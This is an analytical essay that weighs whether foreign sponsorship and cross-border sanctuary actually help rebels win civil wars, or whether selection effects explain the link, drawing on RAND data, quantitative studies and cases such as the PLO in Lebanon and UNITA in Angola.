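Rebels' relative strength depends on the government they fight as well as their own ability. If the governments that sponsors avoid confronting are harder to beat, unsupported rebels will lose more often because they face tougher opponents.

Sponsors have reason to fear some governments. Israel has repeatedly used force against neighbours that supported its enemies, and South Africa attacked African National Congress bases inside Mozambique in 1983 and 1987. Retaliation is even more dangerous when the government has a powerful ally. A government can also try to win over potential sponsors through diplomacy, which is much harder for rebels because they cannot make equally credible promises to other states.

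Johnson, Leeds and Savun (2024), in *Alliances and Civil War Intervention*, studied how this worked in civil conflicts between 1975 and 2017. They compared several types of military agreement:

| The foreign state had promised to | Help for the government | Help for the rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the government in a crisis | More equipment, training and intelligence | No clear pattern reported |
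| Defend the government | More troops and more of other kinds of help | No clear pattern reported |
| Stay neutral or not attack | No increase | Less likely, especially troops |

The agreements associated with less help for rebels bound the potential sponsor itself, which is somewhat different from an ally deterring other countries. A state that has promised not to attack its neighbour may already have no wish to harm it, so the promise may not be what restrains it. For the selection argument, however, the reason for the restraint matters less than whether governments that benefit from it are also harder to defeat. A government with peaceful neighbours can still have a weak army, and Johnson and colleagues did not test the connection because they studied who intervened rather than who won.

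Some evidence suggests instead that supported rebels face stronger opponents. Sponsors often turn to rebels because the government they oppose is too powerful to attack directly, and Salehyan and colleagues found that rebels were more likely to have support when the government did too. In Angola, American and South African help for the UNITA rebels led the Soviet Union and Cuba to help the government, which kept the two sides roughly balanced. When helping rebels draws in help for the government, a simple comparison of win rates understates what the rebels' sponsors would achieve against a government with no backers.

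The rebels' goals may also matter. Siegel (2018), in *How Rebels' Goals Affect the Provision and Impact of Military Support*, hypothesizes that rebels who want to overthrow the central government, rather than secede, are most likely to attract sponsors militarily stronger than that government. If so, these rebels would tend to face governments that are weak relative to their foreign enemies, and that weakness might help the rebels even if the sponsor did very little.

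Lyall and Wilson found that the link between foreign support for rebels and government failure remained after they adjusted for the government's military and economic power, so differences in the size of armies and economies are unlikely to explain all of it. They did not adjust for neutrality pacts or foreign help to the government, so a government's diplomatic position could still affect both the support its rebels receive and the war's outcome.

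David Cunningham argues in *Preventing Civil War* (2016) that dissidents do not start a civil war when they expect a foreign power to rescue the government, because they see no chance of winning by force. In Bolivia, opponents of the government expected American intervention during the Cold War and turned to nonviolent methods. Studies of insurgencies leave out these dissidents, who would have faced some of the best-protected governments. This makes it less likely that the unsupported rebels in those studies lost mainly because their opponents had powerful foreign backers.

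### Who is left without a sponsor

Grauer and Tierney (2018), in *The Arsenal of Insurrection*, found that a rebel group's chance of receiving foreign aid rose from about one in five to about four in five over two centuries. Great powers were the typical patrons at first, then lesser states, and later non-state actors. They attribute the change to competition between great powers, the spread of the idea that nations have a right to govern themselves, and globalization.

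These causes have little to do with the quality of particular rebel groups, so the rise in aid seems useful for testing whether support works. If support had no effect and only went to groups that would have won anyway, giving it to many more groups should not have increased the number of rebel victories. Grauer and Tierney note that rebel victories have become more likely since the nineteenth century.

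But the same causes may have helped rebels directly. As the idea of national self-determination spread, foreign states became more willing to help anti-colonial movements, and the empires probably became less willing to keep fighting them. If modern armies also became worse at identifying insurgents, as Lyall and Wilson argue, rebels would have won more often even without more aid. The two trends are consistent with the causal view, but too much else changed over the same two centuries for them to be strong evidence for it.

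Selection can matter just as much when most rebels have help as when few do, because the groups left without it may be unusually weak. Suppose rebels fall into five equal classes that would win 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of their wars unaided, and that aid does nothing. If only the best class has aid, supported groups win 50% of the time and the others 25%. If all but the worst class have it, supported groups win 35% of the time and the others 10%. The gap is 25 points either way. Such a gap might have arisen in the nineteenth century because sponsors chose the best rebels, and in recent decades because they rejected the worst.

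Whether the unsupported groups are the worst depends partly on how researchers define support. Grauer and Tierney's figure of four in five includes help from non-state actors. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl report that foreign governments helped roughly half of rebel groups. In Rubin and Malone's data, 65% of the groups that fought civil wars had a sponsor at some point, but only 26% of all groups did. Most of the groups without sponsors never fought a civil war. Studies of insurgencies leave these out, so the unsupported groups they include are the ones that managed to fight a war without help.

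Rubin and Malone list Shining Path in Peru, the Tigray People's Liberation Front in Ethiopia and the Communist Party of Nepal among the most lethal and durable insurgencies, and count all three as having fought without foreign support. Peru captured Shining Path's leader in 1992, and the movement never recovered. The Tigrayan rebels led the coalition that took Ethiopia's capital in 1991, and Nepal's communists fought until a 2006 peace agreement that allowed them to enter government. These are prominent cases and may not be typical, but they show that sponsors did not back every rebel group capable of challenging a state.

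## The view that sanctuary follows from rebel strength or a neighbour's weakness

A foreign government has to decide to send rifles, but rebels can sometimes occupy its territory without its consent. On this view, whether rebels have sanctuary depends largely on how strong they are compared with the government they are fighting and with the neighbour whose land they use. The high win rate of rebels with sanctuary would then partly reflect this balance of forces.

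Rebels may have sanctuary because they have grown too strong for a weak neighbour to expel, or because a neighbour expects them to win and wants their goodwill. Such rebels would have had good prospects without sanctuary, so their success makes it look more useful than it is. Rebels may also flee across a border because the government has beaten them, and their poor prospects make sanctuary look less useful than it is.

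### Rebels too strong for their host

On 1 January 1965, the Palestinian group Fatah announced its first raid into Israel. *Sanctuary and Survival* (Brynen, 1990) reports that Lebanese security forces had arrested the raiders before they reached the border. After Israel defeated the Arab armies in 1967, the Palestinian guerrilla groups grew quickly and took control of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). The Lebanese army tried and failed to suppress them in 1969, and in the Cairo Agreement that November, Lebanon accepted the PLO's armed presence on its territory. The army tried again in 1973 and had to settle for the same terms.

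Lebanon lost control of the Palestinian groups as they grew between 1965 and 1969, which is what this view predicts. *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (Byman, Chalk and colleagues, 2001) similarly concludes that Lebanon sheltered these groups mostly because its government was too weak to defeat them. But the Palestinians did not rely only on their own fighters. Brynen attributes their success in 1969 to wide support among the Lebanese public and to pressure on Lebanon from Egypt and Syria. Foreign support therefore helped the PLO obtain its sanctuary.

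The PLO failed in Jordan, where the army drove it out in 1970 and 1971 in a civil war that caused many thousands of casualties. It had much the same leaders and resources in Jordan as in Lebanon, so most of the difference must have come from the hosts. Jordan's king had a loyal army, while Lebanon's government was so divided that many of its own politicians had to defend the guerrillas in public.

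Although the PLO was too strong for Lebanon, it was far from strong enough to defeat Israel, which invaded Lebanon in 1982, besieged Beirut for two months and forced the PLO's fighters to leave. Rebels who impose themselves on a host make sanctuary look more useful than it is only if they are also strong compared with the incumbent, and the PLO was not. Brynen adds that rebels seldom have more military power than the state they shelter in. A neighbour's weakness, or its lack of interest in a remote border region, probably explains more cases than rebel strength does.

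A neighbour's weakness can still be a confounder. Poor and badly governed states often border one another, so rebels with a weak neighbour may also be fighting a weak government. They would then win more often than other rebels even if they never crossed the border.

### Hosts that expect the rebels to win

A government that shelters the next rulers of a neighbouring country can expect some gratitude. Byman and colleagues find this kind of opportunism in diplomatic support, where foreign governments rarely give weak rebels more than token political backing but may champion them once they are succeeding. But recognizing a movement is much safer than housing it, and by the time rebels are clearly winning, they may no longer need another state's land.

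Many states also shelter groups that are unlikely to win. Byman (2012) points out in *Why do states support terrorism?* that terrorist groups often have little chance of winning, particularly at first. Insurgent groups are usually larger than terrorist groups, but the same states often support both for similar reasons, such as hurting a rival. The expectation of victory is therefore probably not the usual reason states give shelter.

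Fear of retaliation is more common and can produce the same bias. Brynen describes research on Zambia, which hosted movements fighting the white-minority governments of Rhodesia and South Africa. Zambia restricted the movements when their activities threatened to provoke an unacceptable attack, and relaxed its controls when an attack became less likely or less dangerous. Mozambique had long supported the African National Congress (ANC), but in 1984, under military and economic pressure from South Africa, it signed a security agreement and expelled the ANC's personnel.

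A powerful government can therefore deprive rebels of sanctuary by threatening their hosts, and it is also more likely to defeat the rebels in battle. Rebels without sanctuary may have a poor record partly because they were fighting stronger governments. This could be true even if no host tried to predict who would win.

Researchers can address this problem by comparing rebels who fought the same government. Byman and colleagues think the ANC did better than a rival, the Pan Africanist Congress, partly because the ANC could train and rest in Mozambique while its rival had no such refuge. The comparison controls for South Africa's strength but not for differences between the two movements, including whatever led Mozambique to prefer the ANC.

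### Refuge after a defeat

The Taliban went to Pakistan in 2001 because they had lost Afghanistan. Their leaders settled in Quetta, and their fighters also used the tribal areas along the border. A researcher who compared Afghan armed groups in 2002 would have found that only the defeated side had sanctuary. A similar comparison in August 2021, when the Taliban returned to power, would have made the Pakistani bases look like a great advantage.

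The Iraqi Kurds are another example. When they went to war with the government in 1974, the Iraqi army made many of their traditional mountain bases unusable. They came to depend on shelter and supplies from Iran, and this support enabled them to launch several counter-offensives. Brynen writes that rebels generally prefer bases in their own country, partly because holding territory there is a sign of power, and turn to foreign bases when the government shuts them out. The PLO also became more dependent on Lebanon after its defeat in Jordan.

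If every group suffered such a defeat, some would escape across a border, the government would destroy many of the others, and the difference in their success would be a fair measure of what the refuge was worth. But some rebels do well enough at home that they never need to leave, and they distort the comparison by raising the win rate of groups without foreign sanctuary. Mao's army in China, the Yugoslav partisans and Castro's rebels in Cuba all relied almost entirely on bases inside their own countries. Brynen considers such successes relatively rare, so the effect on the totals is probably modest.

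### RAND's voluntary and involuntary cases

RAND's counts provide a rough test, because they separate hosts that permitted the rebels' presence from hosts that could not prevent it. These are the results for the 73 ended cases:

| Sanctuary | Rebel win | Mixed result | Government win | Rebels' share of wins | Government's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 20 | 10 | 12 | 48% | 29% |
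| Involuntary | 3 | 4 | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| None | 3 | 5 | 13 | 14% | 62% |

If rebels got sanctuary mainly by being strong enough to defy their hosts, those with involuntary sanctuary should have the best record. They won 3 of 10 wars, a smaller share than rebels whose hosts accepted them. This is some evidence that rebel strength does not explain the overall pattern.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a strong enough group can force its host to accept it. Lebanon signed the Cairo Agreement, which appears to show consent, after its army had failed to suppress the PLO. Classifying such cases as voluntary removes some of the strongest groups from the involuntary category. RAND made this more likely by counting hosts that merely tolerated rebels as voluntary. It also treated the Taliban's refuge in Pakistan as voluntary for practical purposes, although Pakistan's army was fighting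 some of the militants on its side of the border.

RAND suggests a different explanation for the gap. Voluntary sanctuary may be a sign of wider and more valuable help from the host, such as money, weapons and supply routes. Rebels hiding in a state that cannot evict them may be confined to remote jungle or mountains, where it is hard to build an organization. Of the 14 groups with involuntary sanctuary, including those still fighting, five had no outside support and three had only a little.

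A rough calculation supports this reading. In RAND's data, rebels with state support won 48% of their wars, and those with no outside support won 6%. If all five unsupported groups were among the ten whose wars had ended, and the other five had a state sponsor, the ten would have won 2.7 wars between them at those rates. They won three. The differences in support are therefore large enough to account for the whole gap between involuntary and voluntary sanctuary. RAND's regression also supports this reading, since state support was statistically significant and sanctuary was not.

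Government win rates suggest that shelter helped rebels even without a willing host. Governments won only about 30% of wars against rebels with either kind of sanctuary, compared with 62% against rebels with none. Groups with involuntary sanctuary avoided defeat as often as groups with willing hosts, but more of their wars had mixed results, as we would expect if a refuge kept rebels alive but they needed a sponsor's money and weapons to win. RAND correctly says that groups with involuntary sanctuary did no better than average, but that average includes all the groups with willing hosts. Groups with involuntary sanctuary still won about twice as often as groups with no sanctuary.

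Ten cases are too few to settle any of this. If the wins of all sheltered rebels had been distributed among them at random, the ten groups with involuntary sanctuary would have won three or fewer wars about a quarter of the time. Chance would also produce an advantage as large as theirs over rebels with no sanctuary about a quarter of the time, and a difference in government victories as large as the one observed about one time in ten. One more victory among the ten groups would have raised their win rate from 30% to 40%.

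### Bases abroad and the length of wars

In *Transnational Rebels* (2007), Salehyan used a much larger dataset of civil conflicts from 1951 to 1999, with a threshold of 25 battle deaths a year, and found that conflicts last longer when rebels have foreign bases. Salehyan's dissertation, *Rebels without borders* (2006), details the design and estimates of an earlier version of the analysis.

For each year of each conflict, Salehyan used news archives and histories to score the rebels' presence abroad. Rebels with no presence outside the country scored 0, those who made limited or sporadic use of foreign territory scored 1, and those with extensive and sustained bases scored 2. Salehyan then estimated the chance that a war would continue, using 1,007 cases in which a country had been at war the year before, and adjusted for population, national income, democracy, ethnic diversity and how long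 the war had lasted.

| Use of foreign territory | Chance that the war continues for another year | Average length if that chance never changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 4 years |
| Limited or sporadic | 89% | 9 years |
| Extensive and sustained | 95% | 20 years |

The last column, calculated from Salehyan's percentages, shows how much a few percentage points a year can matter. Long wars give rebels more time to establish a base, so a study that gave each war a single score would find more bases in long wars even if bases had no effect on a war's length. Scoring each year separately avoids this mistake.

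The main objection is that rebels do not set up bases at random times. A group that can organize camps and supply lines in another country is probably hard to destroy anyway, and Salehyan did not adjust for rebel strength. Salehyan used the previous year's score for bases, for a technical reason, but this does not ensure that the cause came before the effect. Each year's score was almost the same as the last (a correlation of 0.95), and a base that existed last year may be the result of strength the rebels had the year before that.

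Some of the dissertation's other estimates are less open to this objection because they concern neighbours instead of bases, and rebels do not choose their country's neighbours. Having a rival state next door raised the chance that a war would continue from 78% to 83%, though this was not statistically significant at the usual level. A civil war next door, which Salehyan used as a sign of a weak neighbour, doubled the yearly risk of a new conflict from 1.5% to 3% but had no clear effect on whether an existing conflict continued. Having a very poor neighbour had no clear effect on whether conflicts started or continued.

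These effects should be smaller than the effect of bases, because many rivals and weak states host no rebels. Even so, if weak neighbours greatly prolonged wars by letting rebels in, a civil war next door should have had a clearer effect on how long conflicts lasted. Some of the large difference between wars with and without foreign bases is therefore probably due to the kind of rebels who have them. How much is hard to say. These estimates are also of how long wars last, and a longer war need not end in a rebel victory.

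### Whether shelter makes groups easier to destroy

Carter (2012), in *A Blessing or a Curse?*, used new data on terrorist groups to examine whether state sponsors help them survive. Carter found that sponsors' resources made groups better able to hold together, but that groups whose sponsors gave them a safe haven were more likely to be forcibly eliminated by the government they were fighting.

Shelter might be dangerous because a group with camps, offices and a known headquarters is easier to find than one scattered among the population. The group also depends on a host whose interests can change, as the ANC found in Mozambique. Che Guevara advised guerrillas to behave on a friendly government's territory as if they were in an enemy camp.

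Carter's finding is also hard to reconcile with the idea that shelter goes mainly to groups that are already strong, because strong groups should be harder to destroy. It fits better with groups seeking shelter when they are in danger. That danger might then explain both the shelter and the destruction, and the shelter itself might not have made destruction more likely. A government may also try harder to destroy a group once a hostile state has taken it in.

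Carter's and Salehyan's findings may be compatible. Carter studied whether terrorist groups survived, while Salehyan studied whether civil conflicts continued, and a conflict can outlast one of the groups fighting in it. Carter's safe havens came from sponsors, who could withdraw them, while Salehyan counted any foreign territory that rebels used. Carter's results are closer to RAND's suggestion that a sponsor's other help is more useful than its territory.

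### How strength and sanctuary can increase each other

People who think sanctuary wins wars can accept that strong rebels obtain it more easily, because a base gained through strength can still make a group stronger. The PLO is again an example. After 1971 it made Lebanon its headquarters, where it built hospitals and clinics, organized workers, women and young people, and expanded its forces. Each gain made the PLO harder for Lebanon to evict, and by 1982 it was running something close to a state.

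Brynen argues that the PLO later lost much of the Lebanese support that had protected it in 1969, as it came to rely on force to keep its position. Byman and colleagues think that years of comfortable sanctuary made its fighters less effective, and cite their poor performance against Israel. Brynen rates that performance more highly, noting that the PLO resisted for longer in 1982 than the Arab armies had in the wars of 1956, 1967 and 1973 combined.

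Suppose that every 1,000 extra fighters allow a rebel group to hold two more camps across the border, and that each camp brings in 250 more fighters. A group that starts with an advantage of 1,000 fighters takes two camps, which bring in 500 fighters. Those 500 can hold another camp, which brings in 250 more, and so on, with each round half the size of the one before. The group ends up with 2,000 extra fighters and four camps. In general:

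final advantage = initial advantage ÷ (1 − *ab*)

Here *a* is the number of fighters that each camp adds, and *b* is the number of camps that each extra fighter makes possible. In the example, *ab* is 250 × 0.002, or 0.5, so the initial advantage doubles. The formula works only when *ab* is less than 1. Otherwise each round of growth would be at least as large as the last, and the group would keep growing until it ran out of recruits or land.

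A researcher who sees only the end of this process finds that the group has four more camps and 2,000 more fighters than a similar group without the initial advantage. Dividing one by the other suggests that each camp is worth 500 fighters, twice the true figure. Three quite different histories would produce this result:

| What happened | Extra fighters at the start | Fighters added by each camp | Extra fighters at the end | Camps at the end |
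|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong group took the camps, which added nothing | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Strength and camps increased each other | 1,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 4 |
| A friendly host gave the group the camps | 0 | 500 | 2,000 | 4 |

Closing the border early would not change the group's size in the top row, would halve its final advantage in the middle row and would remove all of it in the bottom row. Comparing more groups at the end of their wars would not help, because there are two unknown effects and only one observed relationship. Knowing each group's strength before it had a base would rule out some of these histories. A natural experiment would be better still, and Hugo Chávez's rise to power in Venezuela may have provided one for the FARC in Colombia.

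## The view that support goes to struggling rebels and prolongs wars

A sponsor that wants to hurt a rival government does not need the rebels to win. It may prefer a weak group that depends on it, and it may step in only when the rebels are close to defeat. On this view, support goes largely to groups with poor prospects and mostly keeps them fighting longer.

This view combines two claims, that sponsors back struggling rebels and that their support prolongs wars without deciding them. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. If sponsors do pick struggling rebels, a simple comparison of win rates makes support look less useful than it is, as in the earlier example, where support tripled a weak group's chances but seemed to achieve nothing. Support that only prolongs wars helps rebels survive but does little to put them in power.

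### Aims short of victory

In 1962, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, helped republicans in North Yemen overthrow the monarchy, and then sent at least 40,000 soldiers to protect the new government. The royalists fled, began an insurgency and asked Saudi Arabia for help. According to RAND, the Saudis held back for six months, although they feared Nasser wanted the whole Arabian peninsula. They began to fund the royalists in April 1963, after Egyptian aircraft attacked Saudi villages.

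Saudi Arabia gave the Yemeni royalists money and political backing but no substantial equipment or training. RAND judges that this was enough to bring the war to a standstill about a year after the coup. Egypt lost more than 25,000 troops in Yemen, and in 1967 it withdrew many of the rest to face Israel. The royalists eventually settled for a share of power in the republic.

This case fits the view closely. The royalists had already lost power when Saudi Arabia began supporting them, and the Saudis' main concern was Egypt. A stalemate that tied down Nasser's army probably served them almost as well as a royalist victory. In a count of rebel victories, the royalists would appear as a supported group that failed to win, even though Saudi money may have saved them from defeat.

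Other states have had still less interest in who governed the country where they intervened. Some of the research that Christopher Linebarger and Andrew Enterline review in a chapter of Mason and Mitchell's *What Do We Know about Civil Wars* (2016) finds that outside states deliberately prolong wars. In the Congo wars of 1996 to 2003, Rwanda wanted to stop raids by Hutu fighters who had fled to Congo after the Rwandan genocide, and Zimbabwe sent troops to obtain precious stones and metals. Libya sent aid to rebels as far away as the Philippines and Northern Ireland, as the political scientist Noel Anderson points out in the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Competitive Intervention, Proxy War, and Military Assistance* (2026).

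Sponsors may also want to keep rebels dependent. A group that is close to winning has less reason to obey its sponsor, and once in power it can tax and recruit for itself. RAND cites the political scientist Bard O'Neill, who describes sponsors that back one rebel group against its rivals to dominate the insurgency or limit another sponsor's influence. RAND advises against supporting foreign insurgencies except for specific short-term goals or to cause disruption.

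None of these motives requires a sponsor to choose weak rebels. A state that wants to damage its rival has good reason to arm the group that can do the most damage, and weak rebels may collapse before they tie down many troops. Salehyan and colleagues found that sponsors prefer moderately strong rebels, which supports the idea that sponsors avoid the strongest groups, but not that they seek out the weakest.

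### Help that arrives late

The evidence that outside powers help the losing side is stronger for governments than for rebels. In RAND's data, governments with foreign troops or aircraft fighting for them won less often than governments with no significant foreign help, and lost almost as often. The largest difference was in mixed results, which made up 47% of the wars with direct help and 19% of the wars without it. If mixed results were spread at random among these 65 wars, governments with direct help would have that many only about 3 times in 100.

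Foreign troops usually go to allies in trouble, so they seem more likely to have turned government defeats into draws than victories into draws. RAND suggests that some interveners arrive after the war has begun to turn decisively against the government. Taken at face value, the figures imply instead that foreign troops turned government victories into draws, and RAND describes some ways this could happen. Foreign soldiers can alienate the population, and too much help can leave the local army unable to fight alone.

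Stephen Gent's *Going in When It Counts* (2008) similarly argues that outside states intervene where they expect to make the most difference, so states that favor a government tend to step in when it faces strong rebels. The governments that receive help are therefore harder to save than the rest, and their poor record is weak evidence of whether the help worked. Mason and Mitchell's book describes the same problem with United Nations peacekeepers, who tend to go to the wars that are hardest to resolve.

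It is less clear that this applies to rebels. Governments are usually stronger at the start of a war, so their allies can wait to see whether the rebels become dangerous. Sponsors of rebels cannot safely wait, because the government may destroy the group first. Most of the foreign-backed groups in San-Akca's data had sponsors before the fighting had killed many people, so those sponsors could hardly have been responding to defeats in a major war, though they may still have chosen weak groups.

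### UNITA's dozen sponsors

UNITA, an Angolan rebel group, lost its war despite having one of the longest lists of sponsors of any insurgency. At least a dozen foreign governments had given it money or military aid by the time its leader, Jonas Savimbi, died in an ambush in 2002.

Savimbi founded UNITA in 1966 to fight Portuguese rule, after training briefly in China. China sent a few weapons and trained a few fighters but never sent a sizeable team of advisers. UNITA's first attacks were daring but badly coordinated, and the Portuguese repelled most of them. One attack did cut an international railway, but this also stopped trade from reaching Zambia, one of UNITA's main sponsors. Egypt soon replaced China as the main supplier but sent too few weapons and trainers to change much. In 1970 UNITA carried out less than 5% of the attacks on Portuguese forces. In the mid-1970s it had perhaps 2,000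 to 3,000 fighters, while each of its two rivals had three or four times as many.

When Portuguese rule collapsed in 1974, UNITA was the weakest of the three rebel movements, but it gained new sponsors. France, West Germany, Saudi Arabia and South Africa backed UNITA and the FNLA against the third movement, the MPLA, which had Soviet support and became the government in 1975. South Africa invaded that year to help UNITA and the FNLA. The Soviet Union then sent the MPLA tanks, rockets and combat aircraft, and Cuba sent thousands of troops. South Africa withdrew, and UNITA retreated to its home territory, no closer to taking the capital.

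The new sponsors' choice supports the claim that rebels with poor prospects can still attract help because of whom they are fighting. China's earlier choice is harder to classify. UNITA was tiny in 1966, but by many accounts Savimbi was a capable organizer, so China may have thought it was backing a promising movement.

RAND attributes much of UNITA's failure to support that was too small and too irregular. It suggests a full Chinese commitment in 1966 might have allowed UNITA to overtake its rivals and take power when the Portuguese left. This is speculative, and RAND admits that trying to prove inadequate support was the main cause of a defeat "may be an exercise in futility". RAND also says China may have been content with less than a UNITA victory, since "not all external sponsors have the best interests of the insurgency in mind".

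RAND's description of sponsors who left within a few months or years also fits the early part of the war better than the later part. According to *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention* (2025), by Jungmin Han and Merve Keskin, South Africa invaded in 1975 and opposed Cuba in Angola until an agreement in 1988. Han and Keskin think foreign aid to both sides kept the war going for decades. UNITA's failure after 1975 therefore had at least as much to do with the help its enemy got as with the unreliability of its own sponsors.

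Datasets that record foreign support only as present or absent can be misleading. They would code UNITA as supported both in 1966, when it received a few Chinese weapons, and in 1975, when South Africa invaded Angola. Counting sponsors can also mislead, since a dozen governments that each give a little may help less than two that send tanks and an army. In Angola the side with the larger and more committed foreign backing won, so the outcome is hardly evidence that support does not matter.

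RAND adds that China tended to back losing causes in Africa, and that none of the insurgencies it supported in Mozambique, South Africa, Namibia, Rhodesia or Angola succeeded. This is too sweeping, because China supported ZANU in Rhodesia, which won the 1980 election that followed the war, and Frelimo, which took power in Mozambique in 1975. RAND attributes the supposed failures to China's inexperience and to competition from the Soviet Union. Even if the list were right, it would be as much evidence that Chinese help was poor as that China chose weak rebels.

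### Money, weapons and training

Different kinds of support could have different effects. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017) argue in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination* that money is especially likely to prolong a war because the government can't tell whether the rebels will spend it on recruits, missiles or luxuries for their leaders. Sawyer and colleagues call such support fungible, meaning that the recipient can turn it into many other things.

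To see why this uncertainty could prevent a settlement, suppose a government and a rebel group are fighting over territory worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting on. If the rebels have spent their foreign money well, they have a 60% chance of winning, so they expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and will accept any offer of at least 50. If they have wasted it, they have a 20% chance of winning and will accept 10. If the government knew which was true, it would offer just enough for the rebels to accept, and the war would end.

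Now suppose the government thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If it offers 50, either type of rebel will accept, and it will keep 50. If it offers 10, the weaker rebels will accept and leave it with 90, but the stronger ones will fight, which leaves it with an average of 40 − 10 = 30. The low offer is worth (90 + 30) ÷ 2 = 60 on average, so the government prefers it, even though the war continues half the time. Strong rebels can't change this by saying they are strong, because weak rebels would say the same.

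Sawyer and colleagues found that wars were less likely to end when the rebels received money or guns. Other kinds of support had no such effect or were associated with wars ending sooner. This is consistent with the argument about uncertainty, but also with sponsors choosing the kind of help to suit the war. A state that expects a long struggle may send money because it costs less than an invasion, in which case the expected length of the war would explain the money.

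Support also differs in whether it helps rebels attack or survive. Weapons and foreign troops can help a group strike targets vital to the government, while a refuge abroad mainly helps it withstand repression. Help with attacking is associated with shorter wars when strong groups receive it, and with a greater chance that one side wins outright. Help with surviving is associated with longer wars. This suggests that whether weapons end a war or prolong it could depend on how close the rebels already were to winning.

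The figures for outright victories combine rebel and government wins, because rebels won only six of these conflicts after the Cold War, so they can't show that weapons help rebels win. More aggressive rebels may also expose themselves to a decisive defeat.

The same data allow a small test of the claim about selection. A group's weakness, measured without counting its foreign backing, had almost no correlation with whether it received help with attacking in a given year. If sponsors had sent weapons mainly to struggling rebels, the correlation should have been clearly positive. There is also little sign that sponsors simply preferred stronger rebels, although this test could miss a preference for groups of middling strength.

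The case that support improves results is strongest for training. *Teaching from experience* found an advantage for rebels whose trainers had once been successful rebels themselves, but not for those whose trainers had never fought a civil war, so what the rebels learned may have mattered more than having a foreign backer. But governments that were once rebels might also be better at recognizing a capable movement, which would produce the same pattern even if their training were useless.

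### Sponsors on opposite sides

When foreign states back opposing sides of a civil war, their support can cancel out. Anderson calls this competitive intervention in the book *Wars Without End*. On the Irregular Warfare Podcast, Anderson reported that it is associated with a 50% lower chance that a war will end at any given time. For example, if wars without it have a 20% chance of ending each year and last five years on average, wars with it would have a 10% chance and last ten. The finding holds during and after the Cold War, and for both great and smaller powers.

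Sponsors limit their support partly because they fear each other. Suppose one state sends rifles to the rebels and another sends rifles to the government. If the first state then sends enough advanced weapons for the rebels to win, the second may send its own troops, and the two sponsors could end up at war. Each therefore has a reason to give its client only enough to survive. This would limit support even from a sponsor that wanted its rebels to win.

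Most foreign help stops well short of an invasion. Anderson found that about 60% of civil wars since 1945 involved foreign weapons and only about 15% involved foreign troops. Fear of escalation could explain this difference, but sending troops is also expensive and unpopular at home, so the figures don't show how often that fear was the reason.

Han and Keskin studied civil conflicts from 1975 to 2017 and counted the pairs of states supporting opposite sides of each conflict in each year. Afghanistan in 2014 had the most, with 200 pairs, because 50 states supported the government and four supported the Taliban. They then estimated how the number of pairs affected the rate at which conflicts ended, adjusting for national income, population, democracy, terrain, territorial aims and the Cold War.

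| In a given year | Change in the rate at which conflicts end |
|---|---|
| Each opposing pair of states | 10.5% lower |
| Each opposing pair of states that are rivals | 29% lower |
| Each opposing pair of states that are not rivals | 10.5% lower |
| Foreign support for one side only, compared with none | 14% lower, not statistically significant |

The last row, calculated from Han and Keskin's published coefficient, shows that support for only one side had no clear effect on how long a conflict lasted. The row combines support for governments and support for rebels, so opposite effects could cancel out in the average. Still, the result suggests that opposition between sponsors prolongs wars more than foreign support itself does, and that rebels with a sponsor may fight long wars largely because the government has one too.

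Han and Keskin argue that each opposing pair makes a peace deal harder because the two states have to trust each other as well as their clients. Either state could secretly rearm its side after a ceasefire. Rivals have more reason to suspect this and to conceal how much help they are giving. When Han and Keskin also adjusted for the number of states involved, each opposing pair still lowered the rate at which wars ended by about 8%, compared with about 3% for each additional state.

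The estimates should not be applied to extreme cases. If every pair reduced the rate by 10.5%, 200 pairs would reduce it to less than a billionth of its normal level, and the war in Afghanistan would never have ended. Many of those 50 states were members of one coalition and would not have had separate vetoes over peace. Wars can also be short when both sides have foreign support. In the Republic of the Congo in 1997, foreign states backed both the president and the rebels, but the rebels won within months with Angola's help.

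Han and Keskin also did not adjust for the balance of strength between the rebels and the government. A war between evenly matched sides would probably last a long time anyway, and gives each side's foreign allies a reason to help. Recording support year by year does not solve this problem. Some of the apparent effect of rival sponsors may therefore come from the kind of war they join.

Another difficulty is that rebels who expect a foreign state to help them may reject a peace offer before any help arrives, or even if none ever does. If the hope of support prolongs wars, some unsupported rebels are already fighting longer because of it, and comparing wars with and without support would miss part of its effect. *Do International Interventions Prolong Civil Conflicts?* tries to account for these expectations by estimating how likely each conflict was to attract foreign intervention.

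### Surviving without winning

A war can end in a rebel victory, a government victory or a settlement. If the yearly chances of each stay the same, the rebels' chance of eventually winning is:

chance of eventual victory = yearly chance of rebel victory ÷ yearly chance that the war ends in any way

Support can therefore affect the length of a war and its outcome differently. In the following example, a war without foreign support has a 12% chance of ending each year.

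| | Yearly chance of rebel win / government win / settlement | Rebels eventually win | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign support | 2% / 8% / 2% | 17% | 8 years |
| Support halves the risk of defeat | 2% / 4% / 2% | 25% | 13 years |
| The government's friends also halve the chance of rebel victory | 1% / 4% / 2% | 14% | 14 years |
| Support for both sides halves all three chances | 1% / 4% / 1% | 17% | 17 years |

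In the second row, surviving longer gives the rebels more opportunities to win. In the third, their sponsor's support has prompted others to help the government, and the rebels are less likely to win than if they had received no support. In the last row, support halves the chance that the war ends, as Anderson found, but does not change the rebels' chance of eventually winning. An estimate of how much support prolongs a war therefore does not show whether it helps rebels win.

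In real wars, the chances of each outcome change over time, which probably makes survival less valuable than the table suggests. Linebarger and Enterline report that victories by either side tend to come early, and that after about five years a negotiated settlement is the most likely outcome. A sponsor that keeps rebels alive past that point may more often get them a seat in government, as Saudi Arabia did for the Yemeni royalists, than control of the whole state. A seat in government is still a considerable benefit for a movement facing destruction.

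This view has trouble explaining RAND's data because, at least on RAND's main count, rebels with state support won more often than survival alone can explain. Among the wars that unsupported rebels did not lose, there was one victory to four mixed results. If support had protected these rebels from every defeat but had not otherwise helped them, and all their wars had ended in that same proportion, they would have won 20% of the time. The supported rebels won 48%. RAND says in one passage that the unsupported groups had three victories, which would raise the 20% to 43%, so this calculation depends heavily on one or two wars.

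Insurgencies with state support also do not seem especially likely to drag on in RAND's list. When the study ended, 8 of the 52 (15%) were still going on, compared with 5 of the 22 with no outside support (23%). These numbers are small and depend partly on when each war began.

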